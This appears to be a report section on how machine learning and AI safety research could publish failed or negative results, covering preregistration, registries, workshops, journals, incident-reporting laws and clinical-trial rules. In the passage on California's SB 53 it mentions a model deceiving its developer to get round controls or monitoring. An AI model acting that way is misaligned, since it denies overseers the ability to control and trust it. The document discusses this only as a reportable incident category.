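In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) recommend registered reports for machine learning, noting that they also let researchers get criticism before paying for the computing. Such criticism might have improved Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, since a reviewer who had seen pilot results could have asked for a harder task.

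The main obstacle is that review can be too slow to keep up with new models. Active Site found that new models can come out even while a trial is running, so a plan that spent months in review could easily describe models that nobody uses any more. Researchers could avoid this by registering a rule for choosing models, such as the three highest scorers on a named benchmark on the day the experiment starts.

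### A plan without a promise

Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they start, without a journal committing to publish the result. This is quicker than getting such a commitment, and it limits their freedom to adjust an experiment until it works.

Experiments on language models leave a lot of room for such adjustment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing models for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. The versions varied the model, the instructions, the question, the size of the irrelevant number and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have published any of these results with an accurate description of the method.

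Vaccaro's template for a plan includes the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for discarding answers. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. To show that a finding holds across several models, they must name the models in advance and report on all of them. They can adapt the study to early results if they write down the rule for doing so first. For instance, they might commit to using harder questions if the models get more than 90% right in a pilot.

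Some economists have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can run thousands of versions without anyone knowing. That danger is real, but low cost also makes cheating easy. A researcher can run the experiment in the morning and, having seen the result, register the "plan" in the afternoon. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can always lie. Preregistration is therefore better at keeping honest researchers from fooling themselves than at protecting readers from fraud.

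Publishing code, which many machine learning researchers already do, lets other people rerun the version that worked but does not show them the versions the researchers abandoned.

Preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). The study, which was itself preregistered, examined how the software built around a model affects the model's safety scores. It found that changing the scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

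The evidence that preregistration alone brings out negative results is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz had found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of others, but its preregistered group included registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. That agreement may matter more than preregistering a plan.

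Machine learning researchers tried out preregistration in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* gave the usual reason for it, which is to avoid wasted repetition. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count these workshops among several small initiatives that drew few submissions compared with the main conferences. They would like publishers to make preregistration compulsory.

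### A registry for safety experiments

Aaron Scher considered combining the two approaches in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Safety researchers would register their plans in a shared database linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish their results. People choosing a project could look up what others had already tried. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day predict how an AI system would behave by using thousands of small negative results, more than a human could read.

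Scher then listed many problems with the registry and ended the post doubting the whole idea. A failed attempt is almost worthless as evidence if the people who made it were not competent, so somebody would have to review the entries, and good reviewers might have more valuable work to do. Private research would be missing. Researchers might not take part, or might find the writing too much work for a venue that their colleagues did not respect. The registry might make research less varied by drawing everyone towards the same published ideas, though it could also stop them from all trying the same bad idea first.

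The most unusual objection is that if the registry left out dangerous research, a novice could look for conspicuous gaps and guess what belonged there. Scher suspected that this argument was too broad, since it would also count against any clear survey of the field.

An invented example shows how the danger could be real but modest. Suppose the field has 200 topics, 60 of them have no entries, and 3 of those 60 are empty because the work is dangerous. Someone who picks an empty topic at random has a 5% chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with 1.5% for someone who picks from all 200. The registry more than triples the chance, but 57 of the 60 topics are empty for other reasons.

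A registered experiment whose results never appear would reveal more, because the entry names the topic. The registry could largely prevent this by sealing entries and publishing only a date and a code computed from the text of the plan. The code would later prove that nobody had altered the plan. A committee like the one Navaie proposes for dangerous results could decide when to unseal it.

The work of registering studies is a stronger objection, at least for human researchers. Anthropic's automated researchers registered their hypotheses with almost no effort. If AI agents do a growing share of safety research, a registry could collect their plans and results automatically, though someone would still have to judge the quality of the experiments.

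Scher preferred two cheaper measures. Respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

### Workshops and conferences

Two workshop series that began in 2020 give researchers somewhere to submit failed results. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" accepts papers about machine learning ideas that were expected to work but did not, and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP does the same for natural language processing. Both offer authors a deadline, an audience, and reviewers who will not count the failure against the paper.

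Appointment committees usually give a workshop paper less weight than a main-conference paper, and workshop reviewers may have little time to find out why something failed. Papers reporting negative results may also be easy to mass-produce, because they don't have to beat any existing method. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with the organisers' agreement, submitted three papers written by an AI system to an "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop. One, about a training method that had not helped, scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned.

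In 2026, the main NeurIPS conference introduced "Negative Results" as one of five paper types that authors could choose from (NeurIPS, 2026). It gave two older papers as models. One was the proof by Kleinberg and his co-authors about fairness in risk scores, and the other showed that existing theories could not explain why neural networks work on data they have not seen.

Under the NeurIPS reviewing rules, a paper in this category must analyse why an experiment did not turn out as hoped, not just report that it didn't. The analysis can use careful experiments, proofs or both. The result must contradict a widely held belief and change how people approach an important question. As an example of a paper that would not qualify, NeurIPS describes a proof that a straight line cannot separate two groups with a curved boundary between them. The proof would be correct, clear and important, but everyone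 already knows the result. Authors do not have to offer a remedy for the failure.

DeepMind's autoencoder result might well have met this standard, since many specialists had expected the opposite. Redwood's injury classifier probably would not have, because the team could not tell whether the method or its own choices caused the failure. A routine test showing that an additional safeguard made no difference would not have met it either.

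The category is still worth having because the conference is so large. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290, or about 24.5%. If 1% of submissions were negative results and reviewers accepted them at the same rate, the conference would publish about 53 a year. The high bar may keep the real number lower. It also gives authors a reason to present a failure as an ordinary paper under the "General" type, which carries no such warning.

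### The Alignment Journal

A new journal was announced in 2026, and its editors write in *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* that negative results "are in scope and we would like more of them". They list proofs that something is impossible, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to make an idea mathematically precise, where the authors can explain the failure. The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

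MIRI's abandoned search for an alternative to gradient descent could have suited the journal if MIRI had been willing to explain what went wrong. Most of the experimental failures described earlier would not be suitable, because the editors reject some kinds of paper without review. These include papers that report what a tool found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and tests of attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. A researcher whose safeguard failed would have to draw a general lesson from the failure before submitting it.

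The organisers plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one draft scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. That summary could be especially valuable for a negative result, because readers need help deciding whether to believe it. Payment might also help recruit people willing to examine a failure closely, though some government employees and foreign students would not be allowed to accept it.

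A reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, to reduce publication bias. One organiser replied that, in their personal view, this was a low priority. The organiser thought that publication bias affected theoretical work less than psychology, and compared the idea to preregistering calculations in mathematics. They agreed that selective reporting was a real problem, but said a single journal could not solve it by demanding preregistration because authors would publish elsewhere.

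This is reasonable for proofs, since a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. But the journal also welcomes experimental studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. Researchers can leave uneventful runs out of these studies, which would therefore benefit from a registered plan even if the journal's other papers would not.

Two of its other rules may help. Every submission must already be available as a preprint, and the journal lists papers on its website while reviewers consider them. A paper reporting a failure therefore stays readable even if the journal rejects it, and outsiders can see which submissions were not published.

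### Posts on forums and blogs

Researchers can also post their results online without going through any of these channels. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes three projects from a sabbatical spent learning about the field. One was a search for evidence that language models multiply numbers by a trick similar to one they use for addition. A pattern in the model's activity tracked the logarithm of a number, but removing the pattern made no significant difference to the model's answers. Another project measured how many random facts a small network could memorise. The result, about two bits per parameter, turned out to be standard already. The third improved a new type of sparse autoencoder by 10% on one measure, but its features still did not seem good enough to justify more work.

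Each account is a few paragraphs long and links to a longer write-up and code. Someone planning a similar project could read all three in five minutes. No journal would have published all of them. DeepMind also published its autoencoder results on a forum, so forum posts can report important findings too.

Even researchers who set out to publish failures tend to choose the more presentable ones. A commenter on *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* did not think the projects were really failures, because most failed projects are never written up. The commenter wanted to hear about projects that failed earlier and about embarrassing mistakes, since newcomers tend to repeat them. One of the code links also led to a private page.

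Posts like this are seldom formally reviewed, and they seldom state the smallest effect the experiment could have detected or use the standard terms that would help someone find them. The author called the next instalment *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* after people complained about using the word "failed" for results that still showed something. Anyone searching for failures is less likely to find it under that title.

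### Laws on reporting incidents

All of these channels depend on somebody wanting to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, compels developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or parameters, without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
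- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The fourth item excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This is understandable, because researchers routinely provoke such behaviour and the office would receive too many reports. But it means the clearest experimental evidence of a model deceiving its makers need not be reported as an incident.

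New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

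A failed experiment is not an incident under any of these laws. If a safeguard does nothing in a laboratory test, the developer can drop it and tell no one while complying fully, because nobody has been hurt and no model has escaped. Incident reports also go to officials, and California's office will publish only anonymous summaries of them.

Other parts of the laws come closer to covering experiments. A large developer in California must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before releasing a new model. The AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models, document the results, and give them to regulators on request. These duties can reveal an unwelcome test result. But they concern the model as a whole, the developer has much freedom to choose the tests, and the public sees only a summary. A developer that tried six safeguards and kept one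 would not normally have to describe the five it rejected.

### What medicine requires

Under American law, the duty to report a clinical trial begins when the trial starts, even if no one is harmed. Since 2007, sponsors of most trials of drugs and medical devices have had to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. They must normally post the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not the treatment worked. Rules in force since 2017 extend the requirement to post results to products that regulators have never approved, which matters because a drug that fails its trials is unlikely to be approved. Sponsors that do not comply risk fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

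Many sponsors have not complied. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that 40.9% of the 4,209 trials with results due had met the deadline, and 63.8% had posted results, on time or late. The regulator had not fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they employ staff to deal with regulators.

The figures are disappointing, but people could calculate them only because the law had created a list of trials, which also let outsiders name the sponsors of the missing 36%. No such list exists for AI safeguards, so nobody can produce a similar figure for them.

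The law on trials also exempts much research, including laboratory research and the earliest trials in people. A similar law for AI should probably be just as narrow, because forcing researchers to register every quick experiment would make the useful results hard to find. It could apply to any test that a developer intends to use as evidence that a released model or safeguard is safe. The developer would register the test beforehand and post the result within a few months, with dangerous details removed. A company that advertised a filter would then have to publish the tests in which the filter did worse than advertised. The company might call its early tests exploratory and register only those it expected to pass, so a regulator would need the power to inspect its records.

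### Which remedy suits which cause

| Why a failure stays unpublished | What could help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The authors expect a journal to refuse it | Registered reports | Failures nobody planned to study |
| They do not know where to send it | Workshops, NeurIPS's new type, the Alignment Journal | Routine failures of safeguards, which are too dull for NeurIPS and not theoretical enough for the Alignment Journal |
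| Writing it up takes too long | Short posts, small grants, automatic registration | Details that a reader needs in order to trust the result |
| They reported only the version that worked | Preregistration, with every tested version disclosed | Plans that dishonest researchers write afterwards |
| An employer wants to keep it private | A legal duty to register tests and post results | Experiments outside the law's scope, and developers who ignore it |
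| Publishing it earns them nothing | Credit in hiring and promotion | Failures that nobody has time to write up |

In the Springer Nature survey, respondents who had kept null results to themselves mentioned rejection or not knowing where to submit far more often than a ban by their institution or funder. If AI researchers are similar, better venues would reveal many more failures than a law would. A law might reveal more important ones, though, because the companies with the most widely used models also have the most to lose from disclosure.

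Credit is the hardest to arrange, because no conference or government controls it. Lee argues that the pressure on researchers will not change unless hiring and promotion committees count published failures as achievements. But small rewards can sometimes change what researchers do. Bell and Kampman describe a psychology journal that began printing a badge on papers whose authors shared their data. The proportion of papers with shared data then rose from 3% to 39%. Writing up a failure is much more work than sharing data, so a badge alone would probably achieve less here. Bell and Kampman also suggest that conferences give an award for reproducible research alongside the best paper award, and a conference could add another for the most useful negative result.
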